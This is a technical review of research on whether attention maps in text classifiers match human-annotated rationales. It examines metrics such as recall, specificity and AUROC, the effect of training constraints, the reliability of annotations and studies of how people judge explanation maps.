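In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tried to keep attention off determiners and punctuation by setting it to zero on every word except nouns, verbs and adjectives. They did this both on a trained network and during training, where the network could adapt to the mask.

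| Map | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.500 |
| Plain attention | 0.648 |
| Word-similarity rule | 0.686 |
| Plain attention, masked after training | 0.717 |
| Attention trained with the mask | 0.726 |

Training with the mask hardly changed the network's accuracy, which was 79.6% with the mask and 80% without it. But most of the improvement seems to come from knowing the parts of speech. The similarity rule, which uses no attention, scored 0.686, so masked attention added only 0.03 to 0.04.

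The mask also limits recall. Nouns, verbs and adjectives make up 72–78% of the highlighted words, depending on the part of the corpus, so a masked map can't include more than that share of them unless words with a weight of zero are also selected. In a contradiction that depends on "not" or "nobody", the mask would exclude the most important word.

The way a mask is applied after training can also change recall and specificity without changing AUROC. According to the paper's formula, masking after training applies softmax a second time, to weights that are already between 0 and 1. This keeps the words in the same order but makes their weights nearly equal. In the restaurant review, the mask would keep "rude", "waiter", "brought", "cold", "salty" and "soup". After the second softmax, the smallest of these weights would be 77% of the largest, so all six words would pass a cut-off of 0.5, giving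 a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.57. If the experimenter instead set the other weights to zero without a second softmax, recall would be 0.67 and specificity 0.86. AUROC would be 0.90 in both cases.

### Penalising spread-out attention

A mask requires software that identifies parts of speech. The 2022 study also tested a penalty on entropy, which pushes the network to concentrate its attention without specifying where. λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the ordinary training objective.

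| λ | Entropy | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 0.786 | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| 0.001 | 1.86 | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.717 |
| 0.005 | 1.06 | 0.785 | 0.721 | 0.725 |
| 0.006 | 0.93 | 0.786 | 0.727 | 0.722 |
| 0.007 | 0.28 | 0.774 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.764 | 0.648 | 0.584 |
| 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.763 | 0.688 | 0.607 |
| 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.759 | 0.557 | 0.551 |

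Attention matched human annotation best at an entropy of 0.93, equivalent to an even spread over about 2.5 words. At that point the mask no longer helped, which suggests that the network had learned to avoid most of the words the mask would remove. Because the network had no human annotation to learn from, concentrating its attention seems to have been enough to shift that attention towards informative words.

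A slightly stronger penalty eliminated the gain. When a map puts almost all its weight on one word and the other weights are too small to tell apart, its AUROC is the average of its recall and specificity. In a ten-word sentence with two annotated words, the AUROC is 0.75 if the heavily weighted word is annotated and 0.44 if it isn't. An average AUROC of 0.557 would mean that the network put most of its weight on an annotated word a little under 40% of the time.

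Nguyen and colleagues trained only one network for each value of λ, and the results are noisy. AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.688 between λ = 0.008 and 0.009, against the general trend. The steady rise up to λ = 0.006 is more convincing than the exact position of the peak.

The study also compared attention with a saliency map, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. The paper's abstract reports that masked or penalised attention did better than saliency. But saliency did better than plain attention, and with the same mask it did about as well as masked attention. So the study gives no reason to prefer attention when both methods use the same mask.

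### Three constraints on three corpora

The 2023 study extended this work to HateXplain and Yelp-HAT and compared three constraints. In each case, Nguyen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

The first constraint was again an entropy penalty, but the base of the logarithm was the number of tokens. This gives evenly spread attention an entropy of 1 in a text of any length, so the values of λ are not comparable with those from 2022.

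Human supervision was harder to set up because training the weights directly on the yes-or-no marks did not work. The experimenters instead passed each pre-softmax score through a sigmoid, which turns it into a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other tokens, and compared these values with the marks using IoU. The paper gives the IoU itself as the loss, but minimising it would train the network to disagree with the annotators. Since agreement improved, the code presumably minimises one minus the IoU, or the negative IoU.

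This method can rank words well and still produce a map that selects too few of them. Suppose two annotated words have scores of 6 and 3, and all the others have −4. The sigmoid values are about 0.998, 0.95 and 0.02, which nearly match the annotators' labels. But the map uses softmax, which makes the first word's weight 20 times the second's. After min-max scaling, only the first word passes a cut-off of 0.5, so recall is 0.5 even though the ranking is perfect.

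The third constraint pulled attention towards a map built from rules. For e-SNLI, the rules combined parts of speech with similarity to the other sentence. For the reviews and the hate speech posts, they weighted each word by how often annotators had highlighted it. The paper calls this semi-supervision and presents it as a substitute for scarce human annotation, but acknowledges that the rules for the reviews and posts depend indirectly on annotation.

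The experimenters ran everything three times and used AUPRC as the main score. With a single recurrent layer, human supervision and the entropy penalty improved the match with human annotation on all three corpora. The rule-based map helped on e-SNLI and Yelp-HAT but did little on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. The map's own AUPRC was 0.65 on Yelp-HAT and 0.52 on HateXplain. The networks trained on it ended up close to those values, and would not be expected to do much better because they learned to imitate it.

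The constraints sometimes reduced accuracy. On e-SNLI, the classifier's F-score fell from 0.815 to about 0.793 at λ = 0.06 with the entropy penalty. In one example, the map had narrowed to "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis. "Rug" is relevant, since the sentences are about children on a rug, but "with" is not a plausible reason for the classification. Human supervision also lowered performance on e-SNLI, so the paper's claim that it does not reduce accuracy holds only for the other two corpora. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this drop to the e-SNLI instructions, which led annotators to leave out words the classifier needs.

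### What happened to recall under the penalty?

The same study plots recall and specificity at a cut-off of 0.5 as λ increases. Nguyen and colleagues may have swapped the two measures here. They report that the entropy penalty raised recall and lowered specificity on e-SNLI and HateXplain, but they describe the resulting model as conservative, meaning that it drops words rather than highlighting implausible ones. Such a model should have low recall and high specificity.

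The paper's remarks on human supervision also point to a swap. According to the paper, supervision does the opposite of the penalty, highlighting more correct words but also more false positives. Supervision therefore raises recall and lowers specificity, so the penalty should have lowered recall and raised specificity. The paper's conclusion also warns that the penalty may delete too many plausible words.

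A programming error other than treating unannotated tokens as the positive class could also have produced this pattern. The code might have received the map and the annotation in the wrong order, and so treated the annotation as the prediction and the map as the correct answer. The value reported as recall would then be precision, and the value reported as specificity would be the share of unselected tokens that are unannotated. The two versions of the restaurant review show the effect of each error.

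| Calculation | Original map | Sharper map |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| "Recall", classes exchanged | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| "Specificity", classes exchanged | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "Recall", map and annotation exchanged | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "Specificity", map and annotation exchanged | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Both mistakes make "recall" rise and "specificity" fall as the map gets sharper. The wrong order also explains why the paper attributes the drop in specificity to false negatives, since an annotated word that the map misses would lower "specificity". If so, the paper describes the model correctly and gets only the names of the measures wrong.

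Alternatively, the plotted values may be correct. Recall can rise while specificity falls only if the map selects more tokens, and an entropy penalty doesn't strictly rule that out. For example, if training changes a ten-token map from one weight of 0.30 and nine of about 0.08 to two weights of 0.45 and eight of 0.0125, entropy falls from 2.15 to 1.16, but the number of selected tokens rises from one to two. This would have to happen often to move the average, and it doesn't fit the paper's own example, in which the penalty removes words step by step.

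The paper's text doesn't give the values on the curves, and the abstract of the published version doesn't mention recall or specificity, so it remains unclear whether an entropy penalty raises recall. Someone would need to check the code before citing the study as evidence that it does.

### Deeper encoders

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of recurrent layers below the attention layer, using one, three or five. Adding layers improved the classifier but made plausible maps harder to obtain under every constraint. The number of layers affected plausibility more than the choice of constraint did. Their explanation is that each layer keeps what is useful for the classification and discards some of what distinguishes one token from another. The vectors that reach the attention layer may then be so similar that it matters little which ones get the weight.

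They conclude that plausible attention in deep transformers "remains doubtful". The evidence is indirect because it comes from a model with five recurrent layers, not a transformer. They also ran preliminary experiments on models like BERT and saw little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible weights, but they report no figures.

### Training a transformer's attention on human marks

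Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide such figures in *BERT, are you paying attention?* (This is Dong Nguyen of Utrecht University, not the Rennes researcher.) They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, on four collections of annotated text. To make the map, they took the attention from the marker at the start of the input, averaged over the heads of the last layer.

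Without any constraint, the maps matched the annotation poorly, so the doubt about plain transformer attention seems justified. With all the training data, DeBERTa's AUROC was 0.53 on short extracts from film reviews, 0.58 on HateXplain and on comments that take a side on a topic, and 0.65 on full film reviews.

The experimenters then added a term that rewarded attention on annotated tokens, and tried five versions of it. As a control, they trained other models to attend to the same number of randomly chosen tokens, avoiding the annotated ones where possible. They also included a constraint that spreads attention out, the reverse of the Rennes penalty. The table gives the results for DeBERTa on HateXplain.

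| Constraint on attention | AUROC of the map | F1 of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Towards annotated tokens, four versions | 0.80–0.82 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Towards annotated tokens, fifth version | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Towards random tokens, five versions | 0.50–0.56 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Spread out | 0.49 | 0.74 |

A transformer can therefore produce a map that agrees well with human annotation, at least on short posts and when trained on human marks. But the classifier did just as well when its attention went to random tokens or was spread out. Agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 among the constrained models, while their F1 scores differed by at most 0.03. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the extra term works mainly as noise that prevents overfitting. In support of this, they trained models on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. The unconstrained models soon began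 to overfit, while those trained on human marks and those trained on random tokens resisted overfitting similarly.

They also computed explanations with SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution by removing words in different combinations. On HateXplain, these explanations had an AUROC of 0.68–0.75 after training on human marks and 0.65–0.74 after training on random tokens. Moving attention to the annotated words made little difference to which words SHAP identified as important.

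Supervision worked much less well on full film reviews, which average 489 tokens, 33 of them annotated. DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.65 to between 0.55 and 0.61, and BERT's changed from 0.64 to between 0.63 and 0.70. This may be partly because of how the experimenters converted the annotations into target attention weights. They applied softmax to ones and zeros, so an annotated token's target weight is always e (about 2.7) times an unannotated token's, however long the text is. In a HateXplain post with 11 of 27 tokens annotated, those 11 together get 65% of the target attention. In an average film review, the annotated tokens get only 16%, so a model that reproduced the target exactly would still put most of its attention on unannotated words.

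That can't be the whole explanation, because one version penalised any attention on unannotated tokens and did no better for DeBERTa. The experimenters also chose the strength of each constraint by how well the model classified, not by how well its map matched the annotation, so a stronger constraint might have produced better maps.

In one experiment, training a model's attention on human annotations helped more than training it on random tokens. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and planted a false clue in up to three quarters of them, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. With the clue in 75% of the training reviews, BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews was 0.55. Training its attention on human annotations with a squared-error term raised this to 0.83, while using random tokens raised it only to 0.57. The model trained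 on human annotations still depended heavily on the clue, and its F1 was 0.01 when the test reviews had the wrong punctuation for their sentiment.

### Learning which heads to use

*Learning to Explain* leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small second network to estimate, from BERT's attention, the probability that a person would mark a given token. For each token, the network receives 24 weights from BERT's last layer. Each of the 12 heads supplies two, the attention from the start marker to the token and the attention from the token back to the marker. The paper trains the network on human annotations for two tasks and tests it on a third.

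Its F1 was higher than that of raw attention, the plain average over heads, on all three tasks: 0.40 against 0.33 on SST-2 (film-review sentences), 0.47 against 0.35 on CoLA (ungrammatical sentences) and 0.47 against 0.36 on HateXplain. So even if no single head gives a plausible map, a combination of heads may contain much of the information. On HateXplain, the weights from each token back to the marker, which most studies ignore, gave an F1 of 0.50 by themselves, higher than the full set of 24.

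However, the F1 scores make the improvement look larger than it is, because the two methods selected very different amounts of text. The trained network used a cut-off of 0.5, while raw attention selected a fixed number of tokens for each collection. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision.

| Collection | Map | Precision | Recall | Selected per annotated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
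| SST-2 | Raw attention | 0.364 | 0.295 | 0.8 |
| SST-2 | Trained network | 0.285 | 0.660 | 2.3 |
| CoLA | Raw attention | 0.214 | 1.000 | 4.7 |
| CoLA | Trained network | 0.349 | 0.707 | 2.0 |
| HateXplain | Raw attention | 0.541 | 0.271 | 0.5 |
| HateXplain | Trained network | 0.466 | 0.478 | 1.0 |

The comparison on CoLA provides almost no evidence about raw attention. The fixed number of tokens to select was 15, the average in training annotation produced by a language model, and shorter sentences were selected whole. Raw attention's recall of 1.000 indicates that this happened nearly every time. Selecting every word makes precision equal to the annotated share, 0.214, and gives an F1 of 0.353, which matches the score reported for raw attention. Its specificity was therefore about 0. By the same calculation, the trained network had a specificity of about 0.64 with a recall of 0.71, so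 it could tell annotated words from the others, but the experiment didn't test whether raw attention can too.

On SST-2, the network found more than twice as many of the annotated words as raw attention did, but its precision was lower, and it selected more than twice as many words as people had marked. Someone who wanted a short explanation might reasonably prefer the raw attention map.

HateXplain is the fairest of the three tests, though raw attention selected only half as many tokens as the annotators did. How much of the network's advantage comes from selecting better words rather than more words depends on the share of tokens that were annotated. If that share were a quarter, Youden's index would rise from 0.19 for raw attention to 0.30 for the network. If it were 38%, as nine annotated words in a post of average length would imply, the index would be about 0.13 for both. The network's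 AUROC, which doesn't depend on how much text it selects, was above 0.7 and well ahead of the methods that use only attention. The improvement is therefore likely real, but probably smaller than the rise in F1 from 0.36 to 0.47 suggests.

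## Is the human annotation a sound reference?

Recall and specificity treat every annotated token as necessary and every unannotated token as irrelevant. Neither assumption is safe, because annotators overlook relevant words and mark unnecessary ones. Either mistake can lower the score of a good attention map.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 20 of them relevant to the answer, and a map selects exactly those 20. The table shows the map's scores against a perfect annotation, one that misses 8 of the relevant tokens, and one that adds 20 irrelevant tokens.

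| Annotated tokens | TP | FN | FP | TN | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 relevant ones | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only 12 of them | 12 | 0 | 8 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| All 20, plus 20 others | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The map appears to select too many tokens when the annotation is incomplete and too few when the annotation includes too much. A researcher who trusted these scores might make the map worse by training it to select fewer tokens in the first case or more in the second.

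Annotation errors can also lower the scores of imperfect maps. If the annotation misses some relevant tokens, measured specificity is too low whenever the map selects these more often than irrelevant tokens, as a useful map should. If the annotation includes needless tokens, measured recall is too low whenever the map selects these less often than relevant ones.

### Relevant words that nobody marked

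DeYoung and colleagues write that the annotations in ERASER are generally sufficient for making a judgment but "not necessarily *comprehensive*". Annotation is sufficient if a reader could reach the answer from the marked words alone, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey of 65 datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) attribute the missing evidence to the instructions, which typically encourage short, sufficient annotation. They give the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer won't waste any more words on it. Marking the two insulting words is sufficient, but the rest of the sentence is also evidence of a negative opinion. If an attention map also selected "waste", that word would count as a false positive.

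In ERASER, exhaustive annotation raised the annotated share of tokens from 7.45% to 19.10% for film reviews, and from 1.38% to 4.47% for some of the clinical-trial articles in Evidence Inference. This suggests how much the original annotation missed. Suppose a map selected exactly the exhaustively annotated tokens, and these included all the original ones. Against the original annotation, its recall would be 1, but its precision would be only 0.39 on the reviews and 0.31 on the articles, and its specificity would be 0.87 and 0.97 respectively. These figures are approximate because the exhaustive annotation covers only some of the documents.

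*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) looked for gaps in human annotation by testing it on classifiers. In a comment with two personal attacks, the annotators marked only one. Deleting the marked words lowered the classifier's confidence by just 0.001, because the other attack was still there. In another example, which asked whether an album came out in 1997, the annotators marked the release date but not the album's title. Given only the marked words, the classifier lost nearly all confidence in its original answer.

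This kind of test can also fail because of the classifier. In one sentence pair, a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" down in the other, and the annotators marked only those two words. A person would see the contradiction from those words alone, but the classifier didn't detect it without the others. The test can therefore identify suspicious annotation, but a person still has to decide whether anything is missing.

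People can also check the annotation directly. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), annotators rated each set of marked words for sufficiency, from 1 to 3, and for compactness, from 1 to 4. A set passed only if it averaged 3 for sufficiency and at least 3.6 for compactness. Sets that failed were corrected and rated again. This procedure catches needless words and insufficient annotation, but it would not show that annotators had left out a second piece of evidence because the first was enough.

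### The rules for e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues encouraged the e-SNLI workers to focus on the less obvious elements of each pair and not on parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats word for word. One of their pairs has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". A worker who followed the instruction might mark "leans", "over" and "touching". A map that selects these three words plus "man" and "truck" in both sentences has perfect recall, but the four extra words lower its specificity to 10/14, or 0.71, and its precision to 3/7, or 0.43.

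These four words are relevant because the entailment holds only if both sentences are about the same man and the same truck. The workers left the words out because they were obvious. Nguyen and colleagues therefore find the e-SNLI annotation unconvincing in some cases.

Workers could highlight only the hypothesis in neutral pairs, which causes a similar problem. In one such pair, the premise mentions a child and a woman, and the hypothesis describes a mother playing with her daughter. The worker explained in writing that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". The worker could not highlight "child" or "woman" because they are in the premise, so a map that selected both words would get two false positives.

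An experimenter can reduce both problems by not counting tokens that the rules told workers to skip or prevented them from marking. In the truck example, excluding all repeated words leaves nine words and raises specificity to 1. This correction works only if workers followed the rules, which was sometimes difficult. Camburu and colleagues note that in many entailment pairs the hypothesis is almost a subset of the premise, so workers had little to mark except repeated words.

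It is also doubtful whether the e-SNLI annotation is comprehensive. DeYoung and colleagues classify it as more or less comprehensive, and Carton and colleagues expect the same, because the texts are short and workers had to identify all relevant words. But for neutral and contradictory pairs, Camburu and colleagues accepted written explanations that gave at least one relevant element. When they checked 1,000 explanations, the error rate for entailment was about 20%, partly because workers often gave only one of several arguments. Workers highlighted words before writing, so if an explanation is incomplete, the highlighting may well be too.

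The annotated share also differs by label. Carton and colleagues report a share close to 40% for entailment pairs and 16% for neutral pairs. Precision depends on this share, so precision measured only on entailment pairs is not directly comparable with precision measured on all three labels.

### What happens when the instructions change?

Chiang and Lee tested the effect of the annotation process by collecting new annotations for 100 sentences from SST-2 and 100 questions from CoS-E, with three workers per text. They first varied the approval rating that workers needed, and then gave selected workers seven different instructions.

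Some workers with approval ratings above 95% marked only the first word, missed obviously important words, or marked apparently random words, many of them stop words. Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work. Chiang and Lee therefore chose workers for the second experiment by hand after a trial task.

These better workers still marked very different amounts of text depending on the instructions.

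| Instruction | Share of words marked, SST-2 | Share of words marked, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a word if removing it would lower your confidence in the answer | 21% | 20% |
| Mark words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical" for it (four versions) | 29–38% | 30–43% |
| Mark parts that support the answer, with examples of short annotation | 36% | 33% |
| Mark parts that support the answer, with examples of whole phrases | 45% | 38% |

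On SST-2, stop words made up 10% of the marked words under the removal instruction and 28% with the examples of whole phrases. The instruction therefore affects whether attention to words such as "the" counts as an error.

Chiang and Lee observe that the words marked under the removal instruction tend to be a subset of those marked under the others. If that were always true, a map that perfectly matched the removal annotation on SST-2 would have a specificity of 1 but a recall of only 0.47 against the whole-phrase annotation. A map that perfectly matched the whole-phrase annotation would have a recall of 1 but a specificity of only 0.70 against the removal annotation.

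The instructions also affected how the explanation methods ranked. Chiang and Lee compared five methods, not including attention, with the SST-2 annotation. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to a word as the input changes from a blank to the real text, scored 0.47 under the removal instruction and 0.34 with the whole-phrase examples. A simpler gradient method scored 0.42 and 0.41, so the order of the two reversed. Each method selected about as many words as the annotators had marked, so the reversal can't be due to one method selecting more text. It may be partly due to chance, though, because the comparison used only 100 sentences and one model.

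The removal instruction produced the highest agreement between workers on SST-2, but not on CoS-E. High agreement also doesn't make the instruction right for every purpose. If a text contains two insults, removing one may not change a reader's confidence, so workers following the instruction could leave both unmarked. Someone who wants a map to include all the evidence needs annotators who were asked to mark every piece of it.

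### When annotators disagree

Annotators given identical instructions often mark different words. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the annotated tokens in HateXplain and 0.62 for those in HateBRXplain, for which two experts annotated 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 0.49 means that annotators disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance.

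One of the paper's examples is a 16-word HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration. All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Two marked "illegal" and "liberal", and one marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". Nobody marked the other seven words. Of two models that Muscato and colleagues trained, one selected the six words that at least two annotators had marked, and the other selected all nine that anyone had marked.

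| Reference | Annotated words | Six-word map: recall, specificity | Nine-word map: recall, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all three | 4 | 1.00, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.58 |
| Marked by at least two (majority) | 6 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.70 |
| Marked by anyone (union) | 9 | 0.67, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Changing from the majority to the union raises the denominator of recall from 6 to 9 and lowers the denominator of specificity from 10 to 7. Leaving out disputed words therefore lowers a map's recall under the union, while including them lowers its specificity under the majority.

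Neither rule is always better. The union keeps every careless mark, a serious drawback given the work Chiang and Lee received from some of their workers. The majority can discard a good reason. The only annotator who marked "idiot" had labelled the post offensive, while the other two had labelled it hate speech. An ordinary insult is a good reason for calling a post offensive but a weaker one for calling it hateful, so the annotators may have disagreed about the words because they disagreed about the label. Mathew and colleagues also note that they could not always get the person who had labelled a post to highlight it, so some highlights in HateXplain may justify a label that somebody else chose.

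#### Graded annotation

An experimenter can keep the disagreement by giving each token a grade g, the share of annotators who marked it. If s is 1 for a selected token and 0 for any other, the two rates become:

graded recall = sum of g × s / sum of g

graded specificity = sum of (1 − g) × (1 − s) / sum of (1 − g)

When every grade is 0 or 1, these formulas are the ordinary ones. Otherwise, they give the same result as comparing the map with each annotator separately and pooling the counts. In the example, the grades add up to 19/3, or 6.33. The six-word map has a graded recall of 16/19 (0.84) and a graded specificity of 27/29 (0.93), while the nine-word map has a graded recall of 1 and a graded specificity of 21/29 (0.72).

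If annotators disagree about any token, no selection can score 1 on both recall and specificity. The selection with the highest Youden's index contains every token whose grade is above the text's average. In this post the average is 0.40, so a word needs two of the three votes, and the six-word map is the best possible. If the average were 0.24, roughly the annotated share in HateXplain, one vote would be enough, and the best map would match the union of the annotators' selections. Grading therefore preserves the disagreement, but ranking maps by Youden's index still applies a voting threshold, which depends on how much of the text people marked.

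#### Training on different versions of the annotation

Muscato and colleagues also trained transformers on majority, union, graded and random versions of the annotation. The table gives the results for one of their two training methods, which trains the model to classify a text while pushing its attention towards the annotated tokens. This method generally matched human annotation better than the other. The graded version appears twice because they tried more than one way of measuring the mismatch between attention and annotation.

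| Annotation used in training | HateXplain: token F1 | HateXplain: AUPRC | HateBRXplain: token F1 | HateBRXplain: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random tokens | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Graded, "soft loss" | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions of the annotation (graded, union and random) generally give better results. The table only partly supports this conclusion for this method. The best graded model did better on HateXplain, but the majority model did better on HateBRXplain, where the annotators agreed more.

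The difference between the two graded models is also hard to explain. The "soft loss" appears to be cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by a term that depends on the annotation, not the model. Training on either should therefore produce similar attention, yet the two models' F1 scores on HateXplain differ by 0.21, seven times the gap between the majority model and the better graded one. An implementation detail, such as how the code scales the two losses, may have mattered more than the choice of annotation. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so chance may also have contributed.

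The paper is also unclear about which annotation the models were tested against. If every model was scored against the majority annotation, the majority model had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of target. If each was scored against its own version, the F1 scores are not comparable. On HateBRXplain, "majority" probably means that both experts marked a token. If one mark had been enough, the majority and union annotations would have been identical, and such a large gap between the two models would be surprising.

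### How well do people score against each other?

A recall of 0.6 may seem poor, but it could be as good as one person's agreement with another. Alpha gives a rough estimate of that human score. Suppose two annotators each mark a share π of the tokens. By chance, they would disagree on 2π(1 − π) of all tokens, so they actually disagree on (1 − α) times that amount. Half of these are tokens that only the first annotator marked, and half are tokens that only the second marked. Scoring the second annotator against the first then gives:

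recall = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − π)

specificity = 1 − (1 − α)π

For HateXplain, α is 0.49 and π is about 0.24, which gives a recall of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.88. The two formulas add up to 1 + α, so Youden's index (recall plus specificity minus 1) for one annotator scored against another equals α, which is 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain. This assumes that annotators mark equal amounts of text and that α was calculated from yes-or-no marks on single tokens. Muscato and colleagues also report the average overlap between annotators as an IoU of 0.35 and 0.67, apparently for HateXplain and HateBRXplain in that order, although their sentence names the Portuguese corpus twice.

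DeYoung and colleagues report human scores for most of ERASER, in most cases by comparing individual annotators with the majority.

| Collection | Annotators per text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 3 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) | 3 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

On e-SNLI, these figures imply a specificity of about 0.93 to 0.96, depending on the estimate of the annotated share. The recall of 0.99 on film reviews is less impressive than it looks. If a majority of two annotators means both of them, the reference contains only tokens that both marked, so each annotator's recall is 1 by definition.

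With three annotators, each person's score against the majority is also too high, because their own vote helps decide the majority. In the immigration post, the annotators average 0.89 recall and 0.90 specificity against the majority. When each is scored against each of the other two individually, the averages fall to 0.77 and 0.83.

A model's map can score higher than human annotators do, although researchers sometimes treat human agreement as a ceiling. The six-word map scores 1 on both rates against the majority, better than the average annotator, because a majority vote removes the choices that only one person makes. It is fairer to score the map and the people against the same individuals. Against the three annotators separately, the map averages 0.88 for recall and 0.93 for specificity, still above the human averages of 0.77 and 0.83. This is a single post, chosen for the paper as an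 illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often models do better than people.

To repeat the comparison on a whole corpus, a researcher needs every annotator's marks, not just the combined version, but those marks are not always public. Wiegreffe and Marasović list four datasets whose creators collected several annotations for each text but released only one. These include the new annotation for film reviews and BoolQ.

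## Do high scores mean that people are convinced, or that the model used those tokens?

High recall and specificity show that a map selects the tokens people marked. There is only weak evidence, mostly from images, that readers find high-scoring maps more convincing (plausibility). High scores also don't imply that the model relied on those tokens (faithfulness), and several experiments show how that inference can fail.

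### Do people prefer maps that match the annotation?

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) compared overlap scores with people's ratings. The study used 100 photographs of cats and dogs, with maps made by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that support a classifier's label. Two hundred online workers rated how well the maps explained the label, on a scale from 1 to 10.

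The researchers scored each map against the animal's outline and against a graded annotation that combined the marks of ten people. The ratings correlated at 0.27 with the outline score and 0.43 with the graded score, so overlap accounted for about 7% and 18% of the variation in ratings. The graded score probably correlated more strongly because people mark some parts of an animal, such as the face, more often than others.

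The raters were also lenient. Nobody rated any map below 3, although several maps scored below 0.3 on both overlap measures. These maps highlighted only one of several animals in the picture. Leaving out the other animals greatly lowers recall, but one cat may be enough to justify the label "cat".

Mohseni and colleagues nevertheless concluded that raters were harsher on missed areas than on extra ones. The evidence is thin. They sorted existing maps by their main type of error instead of varying the errors, and several of the maps with too much background came from pictures of small animals. Their regression also seems to predict the error from the rating, rather than the rating from the error. If so, the steeper line for missed areas could mean only that this error varied more between pictures.

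None of the other user studies described below varied over-selection and under-selection separately either. An experimenter could do this with a 100-token text in which 20 tokens are annotated. One version of the annotation could omit 5 of those tokens, another could add 5 others, and a third could add 20, which lowers specificity as much as the 5 omissions lower recall. Showing each version to different readers would separate the effect of each wrong token from the effect of each percentage point lost in recall or specificity.

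A map's appearance also affects how people rate it. Workers rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smoother maps of the same pictures, and the overlap scores did not explain the difference.

### Maps made from the correct answer

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), Wollek, Graf and colleagues asked three radiologists to look for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in 160 chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-rays with a model's prediction, first without a saliency map and then with one, and rated how useful the map was. For ten of the X-rays, the researchers made the map from the correct outline of the pneumothorax, so it matched the annotation almost perfectly.

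The radiologists rated these maps useful in 19 of 30 cases (63%), which appear to be ten maps rated by three people each. When the model had correctly detected a pneumothorax, they rated its real attention-based maps useful 52% of the time and its real Grad-CAM maps 51% of the time. Yet the real maps matched the outlines poorly. Averaged over cut-offs, only 16% of the area that the attention-based maps selected in this collection was inside the outline, and 11% for Grad-CAM. Much greater overlap therefore came with a modest rise in usefulness. The size of that rise is uncertain, because 30 ratings are compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 46% to 78%.

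The paper also reports 30 ratings of outline-based maps for X-rays where the model had missed the pneumothorax, and 26 of them were "not useful". But three radiologists rating ten maps produce only 30 ratings in total, so this second set probably belongs to the study's ten random maps. If so, the radiologists found random maps useful 13% of the time. Overlap might then matter a lot when it is very low and much less when it is higher, although the model's errors could also have lowered those ratings.

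A radiologist who has already spotted the pneumothorax may find an accurate outline convincing but have no use for it. A map can also be useful because it is unconvincing. Some of the maps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, and the radiologists said afterwards that the maps had helped them recognize this weakness in the model.

### Do matching maps help people decide?

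Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether overlap predicts how well people work with a classifier. (Neither Nguyen belongs to the Rennes group.) In the main study, 320 non-experts saw an image, the classifier's label, its confidence and, in most cases, a visual explanation, then judged whether the label was right. For 150 correctly labelled images from each of two collections, the researchers then compared users' accuracy with three measures of overlap between the heatmap and a human-drawn box around the object.

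The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of objects and animals. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a second method on both collections.

The label was correct in all these images, so a user was right exactly when they accepted it. Accuracy here therefore measures acceptance, which is close to persuasion. Heatmaps that matched the box better were hardly more persuasive. However, the test is noisy because as few as two users saw each image with a given type of explanation, and such noise pushes correlations towards zero.

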